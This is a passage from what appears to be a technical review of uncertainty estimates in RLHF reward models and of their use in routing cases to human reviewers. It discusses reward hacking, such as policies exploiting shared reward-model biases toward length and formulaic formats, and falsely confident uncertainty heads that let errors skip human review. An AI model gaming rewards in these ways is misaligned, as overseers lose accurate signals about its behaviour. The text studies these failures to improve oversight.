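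Whether a fixed threshold works depends on the scale of the reported variance. URM's uncertainty is the sum of its attributes' variances. With a standard deviation of 0.01, each attribute would add only 0.0001, so every response would pass even the strictest threshold. The policy would then train as if there were no penalty, even though the developer would appear to have a safeguard.

Sun and colleagues tracked reward hacking over a longer PPO run with their reward model, PURM. They used Qwen2.5-3B as the policy and GPT-4o-mini to judge its responses against GPT-4o's. The table shows the policy's highest win rate with each reward model and the training step at which it peaked.

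| Reward model | Step of highest win rate | Highest win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 640 | 49.1 |
| Five models, average score | 896 | 47.0 |
| Five models, lowest score | 896 | 50.3 |
| Five models, average minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8 |
| One model with several heads | 832 | 40.7 |
| PURM with a penalty | 960 | 54.7 |

The policy kept improving for 320 steps longer with PURM than with the Bradley–Terry model and reached a higher peak. The benefit depended on the penalty weight. With no penalty, PURM performed much like a Bradley–Terry model, and with a weight of 50 instead of 10, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

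Sun and colleagues again based the uncertainty in this penalty on the overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses, this time ones the policy had written earlier in training. When they instead subtracted the standard deviation that the head outputs, the policy did worse. The success of the full method is therefore weak evidence that the head's own output withstands optimization.

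The overlap can also reward extreme scores. Suppose that every standard deviation is 1 and that all earlier responses score 0. A new response that also scores 0 has an overlap of 1, so it receives the full penalty of 10. A response that scores 4 has an overlap of 0.14 and a penalty of only 1.4. Raising the score by 4 raises the penalized reward by 12.6. If the high score is an error, the penalty increases the incentive to exploit it. Real scores vary more, which would weaken this effect, and the policy did improve in practice. But the formula doesn't generally penalize suspiciously high rewards, so that can't explain the improvement.

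### Errors that an ensemble shares

Disagreement among separately trained reward models is the main alternative to a head's reported uncertainty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this alternative in *Helping or Herding?*. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models. On familiar data, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on two of the tasks, when a pair of models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

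Reward models disagreed more as a policy trained against one of them and reached responses unlike the training data, which is useful behavior for an uncertainty signal. Models from the same pretraining run disagreed less and tended to overrate the responses the others scored highest. Ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles from a single run, and both beat individual models.

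Neither type of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained for factual summaries made them too short, while policies trained for summary quality made them too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. All the ensemble members rewarded these habits, so there was little disagreement to penalize.

In the example with 64 responses, suppose five models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging their scores reduces the winner's average overstatement from 2.3 to 1.0. If half of each model's error variance is common to all five, averaging reduces the overstatement only to 1.8. The models' disagreement reflects only the variance that isn't shared, so it also understates the remaining error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that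 is optimal for the average reward model, which retains any bias the models share.

Some disagreement between reward models is harmless. In a 2024 paper by Banerjee and colleagues, ten reward models trained with identical settings often gave the same response quite different scores. On reasoning questions, the variance of the preferred response's score averaged 4.71, on a scale from 1 to 20. The variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores averaged only 0.09. Most of the disagreement therefore raised or lowered both scores together, which doesn't change which response wins. On chat questions, however, the variance of the difference was 2.37.

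An uncertainty head is even more vulnerable to shared errors than an ensemble. It uses the same features as the reward output, so both can be wrong on the same response.

### Adversarial inputs

An attacker can search for such failures. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that caused four networks that output Dirichlet distributions to choose the wrong class, then checked whether the reported uncertainty flagged the errors. The table shows how well certainty identified correct predictions on CIFAR-10, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, as the changes to the images grew larger.

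| Network | No change | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 evidential loss | 97.9 | 57.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 |
| Posterior Network | 98.7 | 56.2 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Trained to imitate an ensemble | 97.6 | 78.3 | 18.1 | 0.8 |
| Trained with unfamiliar images | 92.9 | 60.5 | 37.6 | 24.9 |

These scores overstate how badly the uncertainty estimates fail. A random ranking would get a score roughly equal to the share of correct predictions, and the attacks reduce that share too. A score of 4 may mainly reflect how few predictions were still correct.

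Kopetzki and colleagues tested whether uncertainty reveals an attack and found that the networks' certainty was often about as high on altered images as on the originals. In one example, a network correctly classified a frog, then classified altered versions as a deer or a bird with similar or higher certainty. Certainty stayed high even though the attack was designed only to change the predicted class. Weaker attacks were easier to detect on two of the four networks.

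They also designed attacks on the uncertainty estimates, which made networks confident about unfamiliar inputs and uncertain about familiar ones. Networks with standard training were not robust to these attacks. So a head that separates ordinary unfamiliar images from familiar ones can still fail when an attacker chooses the unfamiliar images to defeat it.

The experiments covered images and tabular data, and text is harder to alter in small, meaningless steps. But a policy in reinforcement learning doesn't need small steps, because it can write any response that scores well. The closest test for a reward model would be to search for responses with high rewards and low reported uncertainty, then have several people rate them. If they rated those responses worse than others with the same reported reward and uncertainty, the head would be falsely confident on the responses that optimization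 finds.

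## When can the signal decide which cases go to a human?

An uncertainty head can help decide which cases go to a human if it picks out cases that the mean preference alone would miss. Using it to approve cases without review is more demanding, because either the reported uncertainty must be the right size or the developer must set the threshold on labeled data. Most tests that use reward model uncertainty to defer cases don't compare it with using the mean preference.

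### Deferral rules and their cost

A deferral rule hands a case to a human or a stronger system when its uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. If the model keeps K of N cases and gets E of those wrong, its coverage is K/N, its risk is E/K, and the share of cases deferred is 1 − K/N. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the idea goes back to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best tradeoff between errors and rejections. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual goal today, which is to answer as many cases as possible while keeping the risk below a limit.

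The risk–coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage. If the score is useful, the risk falls as the model keeps fewer cases, while a random score leaves it flat. The area under the curve summarizes this in one number, and lower is better. For example, the small model in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) has an area of 0.0128, and a perfect ranking of the same answers would have 0.0028.

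*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) gives four points on such a curve. Its reward model samples many rewards for each response, and p is the probability that one response's reward exceeds the other's. The uncertainty score is 1 − |2p − 1|. On helpfulness pairs from RMB, a benchmark for reward models, accuracy was 80.8% on all pairs and 88.1% on the most certain 70%.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 such pairs a day, each review costs $2, and reviewers are always right. The paper's accuracies then imply the following.

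| Reviews per day | Error rate among kept pairs | Errors caught | Cost per error caught in the last 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.2% | 0 | – |
| 1,000 | 16.4% | 442 | $4.52 |
| 2,000 | 14.0% | 802 | $5.56 |
| 3,000 | 11.9% | 1,088 | $6.99 |

With a budget of $2,000 a day, reviewers catch 442 errors. They would catch 192 if they checked random pairs and 1,000 if the ranking were perfect. If an uncaught error costs $6, the second thousand reviews are worth paying for, but the third thousand are not.

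However, reviewers are not always right about contested pairs. On the 70–30 pair, a model that picks A matches the majority preference. A single reviewer would pick B 30% of the time, so the developer would pay $2 for a decision that is worse on average. Reviews are least useful on pairs like this, where people disagree and the model already predicts the split accurately, and most useful where the model can't predict what people prefer.

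### When the head adds nothing

A prior penalty pushes every pair toward the same concentration τ, so the reported variance, μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1), depends only on how close the mean is to one half. At τ = 12, deferring every pair with a variance above 0.0123 is the same as deferring every pair with a mean between 20% and 80%. This rule needs only the mean, so it is the baseline that an uncertainty head has to beat.

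The older evidential design can end up at the same baseline even though its concentration varies. If the network assigns no evidence to the less likely outcome, that outcome's parameter stays at 1, so 1 − μ = 1/τ. A mean of 90% then always comes with a concentration of 10, and the concentration adds no information to the mean.

Two pairs can have the same mean of 0.9 for different reasons. The first pair is familiar. The model has trained on a thousand similar comparisons, and 90% of people prefer A in each one. The second pair is novel. People all agree on each pair of this kind, preferring A on 90% of the pairs and B on the rest, but the model can't tell which pairs are which. At τ = 12, both pairs get a standard deviation of 0.083, and the rule above defers neither.

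Suppose one reviewer checks each pair in a group of a hundred familiar pairs and a group of a hundred novel ones. The reviewers disagree with the model on about ten pairs in each group. On the familiar pairs, these disagreements reflect minority tastes, and following them would make the result worse for most people, whereas on the novel pairs each disagreement corrects a mistake.

A test that counts disagreements with single votes would miss this difference, as Hoarau's proof implies. A correct concentration therefore helps to predict what most people would choose, and measuring the majority choice takes several votes per pair. It can also help to predict single votes if the mean is too extreme on novel pairs, which may happen after preference training.

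Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, distinguishes between withholding a verdict and buying another label. With two outcomes and apart from a constant factor, the score for withholding is the variance of the Beta distribution. The score for buying one more vote is the amount by which that vote should reduce the variance, which is

μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1)².

One vote removes a third of the variance at τ = 2 but only 0.5% at τ = 200. False confidence distorts this second score, the value of a vote, more than it distorts the variance. If the head reports τ = 1,000 where 10 would be right, the variance is 91 times too small and the value of a vote is about 8,300 times too small, so a developer who compared that value with the price of a review might never pay for one.

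### Sorting a queue and approving automatically

An uncertainty signal only needs to rank cases correctly to sort a review queue. If reviewers have time for 1,000 pairs a day, they check the 1,000 most uncertain ones, regardless of the exact scores. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the Qwen3-4B model was poorly calibrated before fine-tuning, but it still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81. The paper also used confidence to decide when a model should look up documents before answering trivia questions. Looking up documents for 58% of the questions achieved 95% of the possible gain in accuracy.

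False confidence damages a queue when it affects some pairs more than others. If the head underestimates its uncertainty on one type of question, those pairs go to the bottom of the queue and nobody reviews them, so the reviewers' records don't show the problem. Random checks reduce this risk. If 50 of the 1,000 daily reviews go to randomly chosen pairs, reviewers will see about 30 examples a month of a type that makes up 2% of all pairs.

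Automatic approval depends on the size of the uncertainty. Suppose a developer accepts the model's choice without review whenever the head gives less than a 5% chance that most people would disagree. Under Beta(7, 3) that chance is 9%, so the pair goes to a human. Under Beta(70, 30) it is below one in 10,000, so the system approves the choice. If the head outputs Beta(70, 30) when Beta(7, 3) is correct, then for every 1,000 such pairs the system approves about 90 choices that most people would reject, while the head predicts fewer than one.

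The developer can choose the threshold using labeled cases the model has not trained on, rather than rely on the head's own numbers. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) takes this approach with confidence that models state in words. The developer sets a maximum risk, and the system defers every case whose confidence is below the threshold. Conformal methods add a formal guarantee to such a threshold.

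The signal still has to rank cases correctly, and the labeled cases have to resemble later ones. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports a ranking failure on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers. When Llama3-8B was the judge, its agreement with people did not rise steadily with the confidence that one existing method assigned. In simulations, *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) found that the link between confidence and agreement weakens as a judge chooses among more candidates.

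### Routing uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct study of deferral by a reward model, in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 human comparisons to predict which of two responses is better. Its uncertainty u comes from SNGP, not an evidential head, and is higher when a pair's features are further from those of the training pairs. When u exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, for the decision.

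The table shows accuracy when the system sends the most uncertain pairs to the judge and when it sends the same number of random pairs.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
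| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |

Without the judge, accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. When the judge decided every pair, accuracy was 92.3% and 88.1%, respectively. Sending the judge only the most uncertain 42.5% of RewardBench pairs achieved 86% of the gain from sending it every pair.

The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs, so counting calls understates the time they require. Choosing pairs by uncertainty still beat choosing them at random when the runs took equal time. In about 540 seconds on RewardBench, the system reached 90.6% by sending the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs to the judge, and 89.1% by sending a random 42.5%. Human reviewers may also take longer on uncertain cases, so a review budget should count hours as well as cases.

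Xu and colleagues compared u only with random routing, so their results show that it is better than chance at finding pairs worth sending to a human, but not that it is better than the mean. The mean-only rule might do quite well here, since the model divides its score gap by u before computing the preference. A gap of 2 gives a mean of 88% when u is 1 and 81% when u is 1.4, so the mean already moves toward 50% for unfamiliar pairs.

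Routing by topic alone might also produce much of the gain. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 54.2% to 78.3% on code but only from 91.2% to 92.7% on safety. A useful second baseline would send every math and code question to the judge.

The benefit was less clear when the system supplied rewards for training a policy. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the policy won 29.8% of comparisons when the judge had decided the most uncertain 18.3% of training pairs. It won 28.5% when the judge had decided a similar share picked at random and 28.1% when it had decided none. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators but did not test this.

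*Diffusion Reward Models* also lacks the comparison with the mean. The paper concludes that its full reward distributions provide information beyond the mean reward, but its uncertainty score for pairs depends only on p, the predicted preference, so the experiment uses a mean-only rule. The spread of the rewards influences p, and ranking the same pairs by the gap between their mean rewards would show whether that influence matters.

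*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares an uncertainty signal with the margin between the top two scores. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 500 prompts and gave a 95% interval with each score. The system could then obtain reference scores for a quarter of the prompts. Choosing those prompts by interval width achieved 26% of the possible gain over random choice, while choosing the ones with the smallest margin achieved 5%. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time, but they were still useful for ranking.

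This was a weak test of the margin, since the top two scores were equal on 99% of the prompts. GPT-5 also wrote the intervals as text, so the result doesn't carry over to an uncertainty head. A more general lesson comes from the way Landesberg breaks down the gain from a review:

expected gain = chance of an error × average cost of that error.

Interval width had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether GPT-5 was wrong, but 0.34 with the size of the loss when it was wrong. A rule based only on the chance of an error can use up the available human reviews on pairs where either response would be fine.

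### Tests of evidential heads and simple rules

No published study appears to have tested a Beta head on a reward model with human reviewers. The closest evidence on evidential heads comes from *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2026), which used the total Dirichlet variance to decide which images of skin conditions a classifier should leave to someone else. The study set each threshold on separate labeled images to give an error rate of about 10%, then applied it to 1,002 test images.

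| Source of the variance | Accuracy on all images | Share kept | Accuracy on kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network, squared error | 75.2% | 56% | 91.4% |
| Evidential network, expected log loss | 76.1% | 63% | 91.3% |
| Dirichlet fitted to 50 ordinary networks | 79.7% | 70% | 89.9% |

Both evidential heads were useful, since deferral cut their error rates from about 24% to under 9%. The ensemble kept more images, but it started with higher accuracy and used 50 networks instead of one. It kept more partly because it ended slightly above the target error rate, while the evidential networks ended below it.

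The evidential heads are better compared with single ordinary networks. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki computed an uncertainty from the class probabilities of each of 50 ordinary networks, which individually kept between 56% and 69% of the images at the same target. Both evidential results fall within that range, so this experiment gives no evidence that the evidential loss improved deferral.

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested a rule that uses only the mean prediction, deferring images whose predicted probability of glaucoma is near one half. They used 101,442 photographs of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. On images like those in the training data, the more images the rule deferred, the more accurate the model was on the rest. The rule became unreliable when the researchers added noise to the images,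 while two methods that measure uncertainty about the network's weights continued to work. The mean may therefore be enough to decide which cases go to a human as long as the inputs resemble the training data.

One of those two methods reported such small uncertainties that useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. Across the uncertainty methods, a slight change in the threshold sometimes deferred every image. A head whose variance has collapsed would make the threshold just as hard to set. Deferring a fixed share of each day's cases avoids this problem, but the error rate among the kept cases can then vary from day to day.

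Training a model to defer did not reliably beat the simpler rules. One such model in the glaucoma study deferred mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference*, a small model passed some answers to a larger one. A learned rule for choosing which answers to pass on did not detectably beat choosing those with the lowest top probability. The intervals for the difference in accuracy ran from a loss of 0.48 points to a gain of 0.41. The two models rarely differed in a way a better rule could exploit, so the test could not have shown a large benefit.

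Lail's experiments show when a concentration can help choose items for further human labeling. The method uses a language model to predict how people will label an item and gives that prediction a learned weight, measured in labels. The concentration is this weight plus the number of real labels collected so far. Lail applied the method to ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged how two sentences relate. The items started with up to ten known labels, and each selection rule chose 10% of the items for further labeling.

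Choosing by epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for total uncertainty and 8.3 for random choice. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, which is not clearly less than 15.0. The learned weight was close to five labels for almost every item, so nearly all the useful variation in τ came from the number of labels. The main comparison Lail had planned used the value of a further label instead of epistemic uncertainty. That removed 12.7 units, but its advantage over total uncertainty was inconclusive.

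### A test battery

A developer can test whether a head is fit for deciding which cases go to a human by changing the evidence and the training separately. The table lists seven tests.

| Test | What a sound head should do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the mean alone | Catch more errors for the same review budget | The same results as the mean-only rule |
| Train on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 comparisons | Report higher τ with more data, until better estimates no longer help | τ stays constant |
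| Change the prior weight λ tenfold | Keep τ about the same | τ changes almost tenfold |
| Reverse 30% of training votes at random | Move the mean of a unanimous pair to 70% | The mean stays near 100% |
| Copy every training vote ten times | Keep τ the same | τ rises |
| Test on an unfamiliar domain | Report lower τ at the same mean | τ stays the same while errors rise |
| Retest after training a policy | Keep the error rate below the threshold's limit | More kept cases and more errors among them |

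The developer should first test whether the head helps predict errors beyond what the mean already predicts, because otherwise the head isn't needed for deferral. The test takes new pairs with similar means, splits them into halves with high and low τ, and compares how often the model disagrees with most annotators in each half. If the error rates are 5% and 15%, about 140 pairs in each half are enough to detect the difference with 80% power. If they are 9% and 11%, each half needs about 3,500 pairs. The comparison should also include a rule based on the number of similar training examples, since simple counting did as well as Lail's model.

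Reversing votes should mainly increase aleatoric uncertainty, which rises from 0 to 0.21 on a previously unanimous pair. If τ falls only because the mean has moved toward one half, as it can in the older evidential design, the head fails to distinguish disagreement from ignorance. Copying votes adds no information but gives the optimizer ten times as many steps per pass, so it shows whether the concentration grows with training time.

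Collecting several votes on each pair tests the size of τ directly. Suppose ten people judge each of 500 new pairs to which the model assigns a mean of 70% and a concentration of 1,000. If that concentration is correct, the share of votes for A should vary between pairs with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, nearly all of it from having only ten votes per pair. If the correct concentration is 10, the standard deviation should be about 20 points. 500 pairs are enough to distinguish these two cases easily.

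*Diffusion Reward Models* reports a related check using repeated helpfulness ratings. The model's sampled rewards fell into separate groups for 38% of responses whose human ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63% of responses that received both low and high ratings. The model's output therefore partly reflects real disagreement, but this doesn't show that it can identify where a review would help.

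Calibration error can be low even when a model has failed completely. In one training run by Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki, the evidence grew until the average concentration reached about ten million and accuracy fell to chance. Every image received almost the same variance, so no deferral rule could use it to rank them. Yet the calibration error was 0.0025, better than the 0.075 of a successful run, because the network gave each of 100 classes a probability of about 1% and was right about 1% of the time. Counting confident errors, as *RewardUQ* does, and plotting how widely τ varies would usefully supplement calibration error.

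The retest after policy training requires new human votes on responses from the trained policy. For example, the original threshold might have let 80% of cases skip human review, with a 5% error rate among them, but let 90% of the new responses skip it, with a 12% error rate. Per 1,000 cases, unreviewed errors would rise from 40 to 108, while the reviewers' queue would shrink from 200 to 100.

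## Which training methods give a more reliable signal?

The more reliable methods estimate uncertainty from something outside the head's own loss, such as disagreement between models, distance from the training data or errors on held-out labels. None of them measures every kind of uncertainty. Only repeated labels show directly how much true preferences vary among pairs that the model can't tell apart.

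### Uncertainty about the weights

Shen and colleagues attribute the failures of evidential heads to their use of a single fixed set of weights. A method that uses only one model cannot measure how predictions differ between models, so its loss has to supply an artificial target.

An ensemble produces real differences by training several models. A Laplace approximation trains one model and uses the curvature of its loss to calculate how far the weights could move before the fit became much worse. For a reward that is a linear function of the trunk's features z, *RewardUQ* computes the standard deviation as

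u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ sets the strength of the prior. Each comparison adds to H, which can narrow the spread but never widen it. If there is a single feature, λ = 1, and z and every difference z⁺ − z⁻ equal 1, then u is 1/√(n + 1) after n comparisons. It falls from 1 with no data to 0.1 after 99 comparisons and 0.01 after 9,999. If the training pairs never differed in some feature, the spread stays wide for responses that depend on it.

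Because u is calculated after training, no loss term can lower it. Larger features also raise u, whereas in a linear evidential head they can inflate the concentration.

The size of u is less trustworthy. The exact formula multiplies each comparison by μ(1 − μ), because we learn little from a vote on a near-certain pair. This factor is at most a quarter, and *RewardUQ* leaves it out to save computation. As a result, once the data outweigh the prior, u is at most half its exact value.

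Developers usually apply the method only to the last layer because H becomes very large when it covers the whole model, as Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) explain in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. The last layer of their reward model has about 512 weights, so H has about 262,000 entries. For all 70 million weights of the underlying language model, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁵ entries.

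They use the spread to choose which comparisons to request. On a numerical test problem, choosing an even mix of promising and uncertain options took fewer comparisons than choosing by uncertainty alone. This supports using the spread to choose comparisons, but it doesn't test whether the spread is the right size. A last-layer method also ignores uncertainty about the features, so two responses with identical features get the same spread even if people see them very differently.

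### Comparing four reward models

*RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating a reward and its standard deviation:

- An ensemble of 20 small heads on one frozen trunk.
- An ensemble of eight LoRA adapters. LoRA adds a small number of trainable weights throughout a model, so each member can develop its own features.
- A DPO policy with dropout before its output layer, which computes each score 20 times.
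- A linear head with the Laplace approximation.

The models were trained on three preference datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench. Some started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and others from Skywork models, which are versions of Qwen3 already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons.

To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* combines accuracy with the rates of confident correct and confident wrong predictions. If w is the accuracy, the score is

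(confident and right)/(w + 0.2(1 − w)) − (confident and wrong)/((1 − w) + 0.2w).

A model with 80% accuracy scores 0.46 if it is confident and right on 50% of pairs and confident and wrong on 5%. At that accuracy, one more confident error lowers the score 2.3 times as much as one more confident correct prediction raises it.

The Laplace head had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it when both trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods with a frozen trunk improved greatly when they started from Skywork, but with general Qwen3 models they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which can adapt the features.

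Scores improved less as models grew larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in the larger models. As size increased, the rate of confident errors fell more slowly than the rate of confident correct predictions rose. The average calibration error mostly stayed below 0.10 and the error of the bounds below 0.04. The exception was the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose bound error rose sharply.

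However, a better starting model can raise the ranking score without improving the uncertainty estimates. A model with 90% accuracy and zero-width intervals would be confident on every pair and score 0.62, well above the 0.46 in the example. The Skywork models' advantage therefore comes partly from higher accuracy.

The test of the bounds has a similar gap because it checks only averages over groups of pairs. If a model predicts exactly 70%, with no interval, for every pair in a group, and 70% of the group's votes agree with it, the model passes even if the true shares for individual pairs range from 40% to 100%.

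The ensemble of small heads may also keep some disagreement no matter how much data it is trained on. An optional penalty holds each head near its random starting weights so that the heads don't all become alike. The penalty's strength relative to the average loss doesn't fall as the dataset grows, and a prior penalty applied once per vote has the same flaw. *RewardUQ* did not vary the amount of data while holding everything else fixed, and it did not include evidential heads or policy training.

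### Giving the head a real target

An ensemble can also teach an evidential head. Bengs and colleagues had objected that a head never observes several values of p for the same input. Several models provide several estimates of p, and a head can learn their spread. Shen and colleagues do this with bootstrap distillation:

1. Draw several random subsets of the training data and train an ordinary model on each.
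2. Record the probabilities that all the models give for each training input.
3. Train one network to output a Dirichlet distribution under which the recorded probabilities are likely.
4. Use only this network for new inputs.

Suppose five models predict that 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% of people prefer A. A Beta distribution with the same mean and variance has a concentration of 41. If the predictions instead run from 50% to 90% in steps of ten points, the concentration falls to 9.5. The concentration now depends on how much the models disagree rather than on a penalty weight the developer chooses.

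On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, bootstrap distillation was the best or nearly the best of nine methods at detecting unfamiliar images and flagging errors. It also fixed the problem of reported epistemic uncertainty staying constant as the training set grew. Shen and colleagues expect this uncertainty to vanish with unlimited data, but leave a full analysis for large networks to future work.

Most of the extra computation is in training, because the finished network needs only one pass. The network can still learn false confidence from its teachers. If all five models make the same mistake, the likelihood keeps rising as the concentration grows, so training rewards confidence in that mistake. Models may also agree too readily on examples they have memorized, so Khorasani and colleagues scored each comparison with a pilot that had not trained on its prompt.

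*Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) applies distillation to a language model, Mistral 7B. The teacher is the model itself, which answers each question under several prompts with the same meaning. The student is a copy with LoRA adapters and a Dirichlet output, trained to match the spread of the teacher's answers. The table compares the teacher and student on four classification tasks.

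| Dataset | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Student's accuracy (%) | Teacher's calibration error | Student's calibration error | Student's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 95.9 | 95.8 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 17× |
| SST-2 film reviews | 95.5 | 95.4 | 0.029 | 0.017 | 14× |
| Yahoo questions | 59.3 | 61.0 | 0.194 | 0.042 | 36× |
| YouTube comments | 87.5 | 90.0 | 0.031 | 0.097 | 11× |

The student matched the teacher's accuracy in a fraction of the running time and was better calibrated on three of the four datasets. But calibration error only assesses the predicted mean. On the YouTube data, the learned concentrations all lay between 2 and 12, and giving every comment a fixed concentration of about 10 worked slightly better, so letting the head vary its concentration added little there.

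A student trained only on Amazon reviews also counted most of its uncertainty from unfamiliar text as noise in the labels rather than as epistemic uncertainty. On YouTube comments, its total uncertainty was 0.59, compared with the teacher's 0.25, but its epistemic uncertainty was only 0.03, compared with 0.08. Its epistemic uncertainty was also below the teacher's on Yahoo questions, though slightly above it on film reviews. It still separated YouTube comments from Amazon reviews with an AUROC of 0.90, so the student's epistemic uncertainty was more reliable for ranking texts than as an absolute value.

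The student had learned the teacher's spread only on Amazon reviews, so its concentration on other text was extrapolated. Distillation needs the teacher's answers but no human labels, so a developer could add unlabeled text from the new domain, or responses from a newly trained policy, to the distillation data.

The choice of teachers determines what the spread among them measures. If the teachers use different prompts, the spread measures how much an answer depends on wording, which more preference data would not necessarily reduce. For a reward model's uncertainty to reflect the amount of data, its teachers need to be trained on different samples of comparisons.

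### Heads on a frozen model

Another option is to finish training the main model, freeze it and then fit the uncertainty head. *Evidential Transformation Network* (ETN) does this with a small module that multiplies all the model's raw outputs by the same positive number. Softplus and a learned constant then turn the results into Dirichlet parameters. The number depends on the input, so the Dirichlet concentration can change from case to case. The multiplication keeps the outputs in the same order, so the model's top answer doesn't change.

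Freezing the language model's weights preserves accuracy when there is little data for fitting the head. On OBQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, a model with ETN answered 88.8% correctly, compared with 80.3% for one whose weights were all fine-tuned with an evidential loss. ETN's concentration also separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 94.6 compared with 76.7.

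The top probability did better still, at 97.2. It also beat ETN's concentration on the study's other three datasets, by 0.6 to 2.8 points. A developer who wanted to catch errors on familiar questions would therefore gain nothing from the concentration.

ETN's training target is also artificial, because its concentration is set by a constant ν, typically about 10,000. With two outcomes and a label of A, the target is Beta(10,000, 1), whether the frozen model trained on ten similar examples or ten thousand. Freezing the trunk doesn't fix this, because the target level of confidence still comes from the loss.

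Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, avoid the problem by leaving out the training loss altogether. They work with SmolVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot using camera images and written instructions. Their method stores the features of the training demonstrations and measures how well these cover a new input z:

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z), where k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2ℓ²)).

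Here Z is the set of stored features, K contains their pairwise similarities, ℓ sets the distance at which similarity fades, and λ is a small constant. With one stored example and λ = 0.01, u is 0.01 at the example itself, 0.64 at a distance of ℓ and almost 1 at 3ℓ. If n examples have identical features, u at that point is λ/(n + λ), or 0.0001 for a hundred examples, so u does depend on the amount of similar data.

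The method also takes little compute. The faster of the two main kernel heads took one GPU-minute per round of data collection, compared with about 44 for adding a second policy and measuring its disagreement with the first. Across ten tasks, the rank correlation between uncertainty and failure was 0.77 for that head and 0.75 for disagreement between the two policies. Counting the demonstrations for each task did as well, at 0.82.

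Choosing difficult cases within a task was harder. Keller and colleagues measured how much success improved when a stronger policy took over the most uncertain cases, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best possible choice scores 1. No method scored above 0.11 on the standard cases, where much of the variation in success was due to chance. When they altered the instructions or images in ways the stronger policy had trained on, the better kernel head scored 0.46 and the two policies 0.40.

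The method can detect only differences that the features preserve. The head that needs less compute failed to detect a three-centimeter error in the robot's reported position (AUROC 0.50), although a separate head given only the robot's state detected it perfectly. The method can also flag harmless changes, such as mild image noise.

For a reward model, the kernel variance would show whether the training data contained similar comparisons. It doesn't depend on the labels, so it would be equally low for pairs on which people agree and pairs on which they split evenly. Like other detectors of unfamiliar inputs, it would also miss errors on familiar questions.

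Freezing the trunk stops the head's loss and the preference loss from interfering with each other, but it does not restore distinctions that preference training has already erased or moderate an extreme mean. If the developer resumes training the trunk, the stored features and the head's weights no longer match it, so the developer has to refit the head.

### Conformal guarantees

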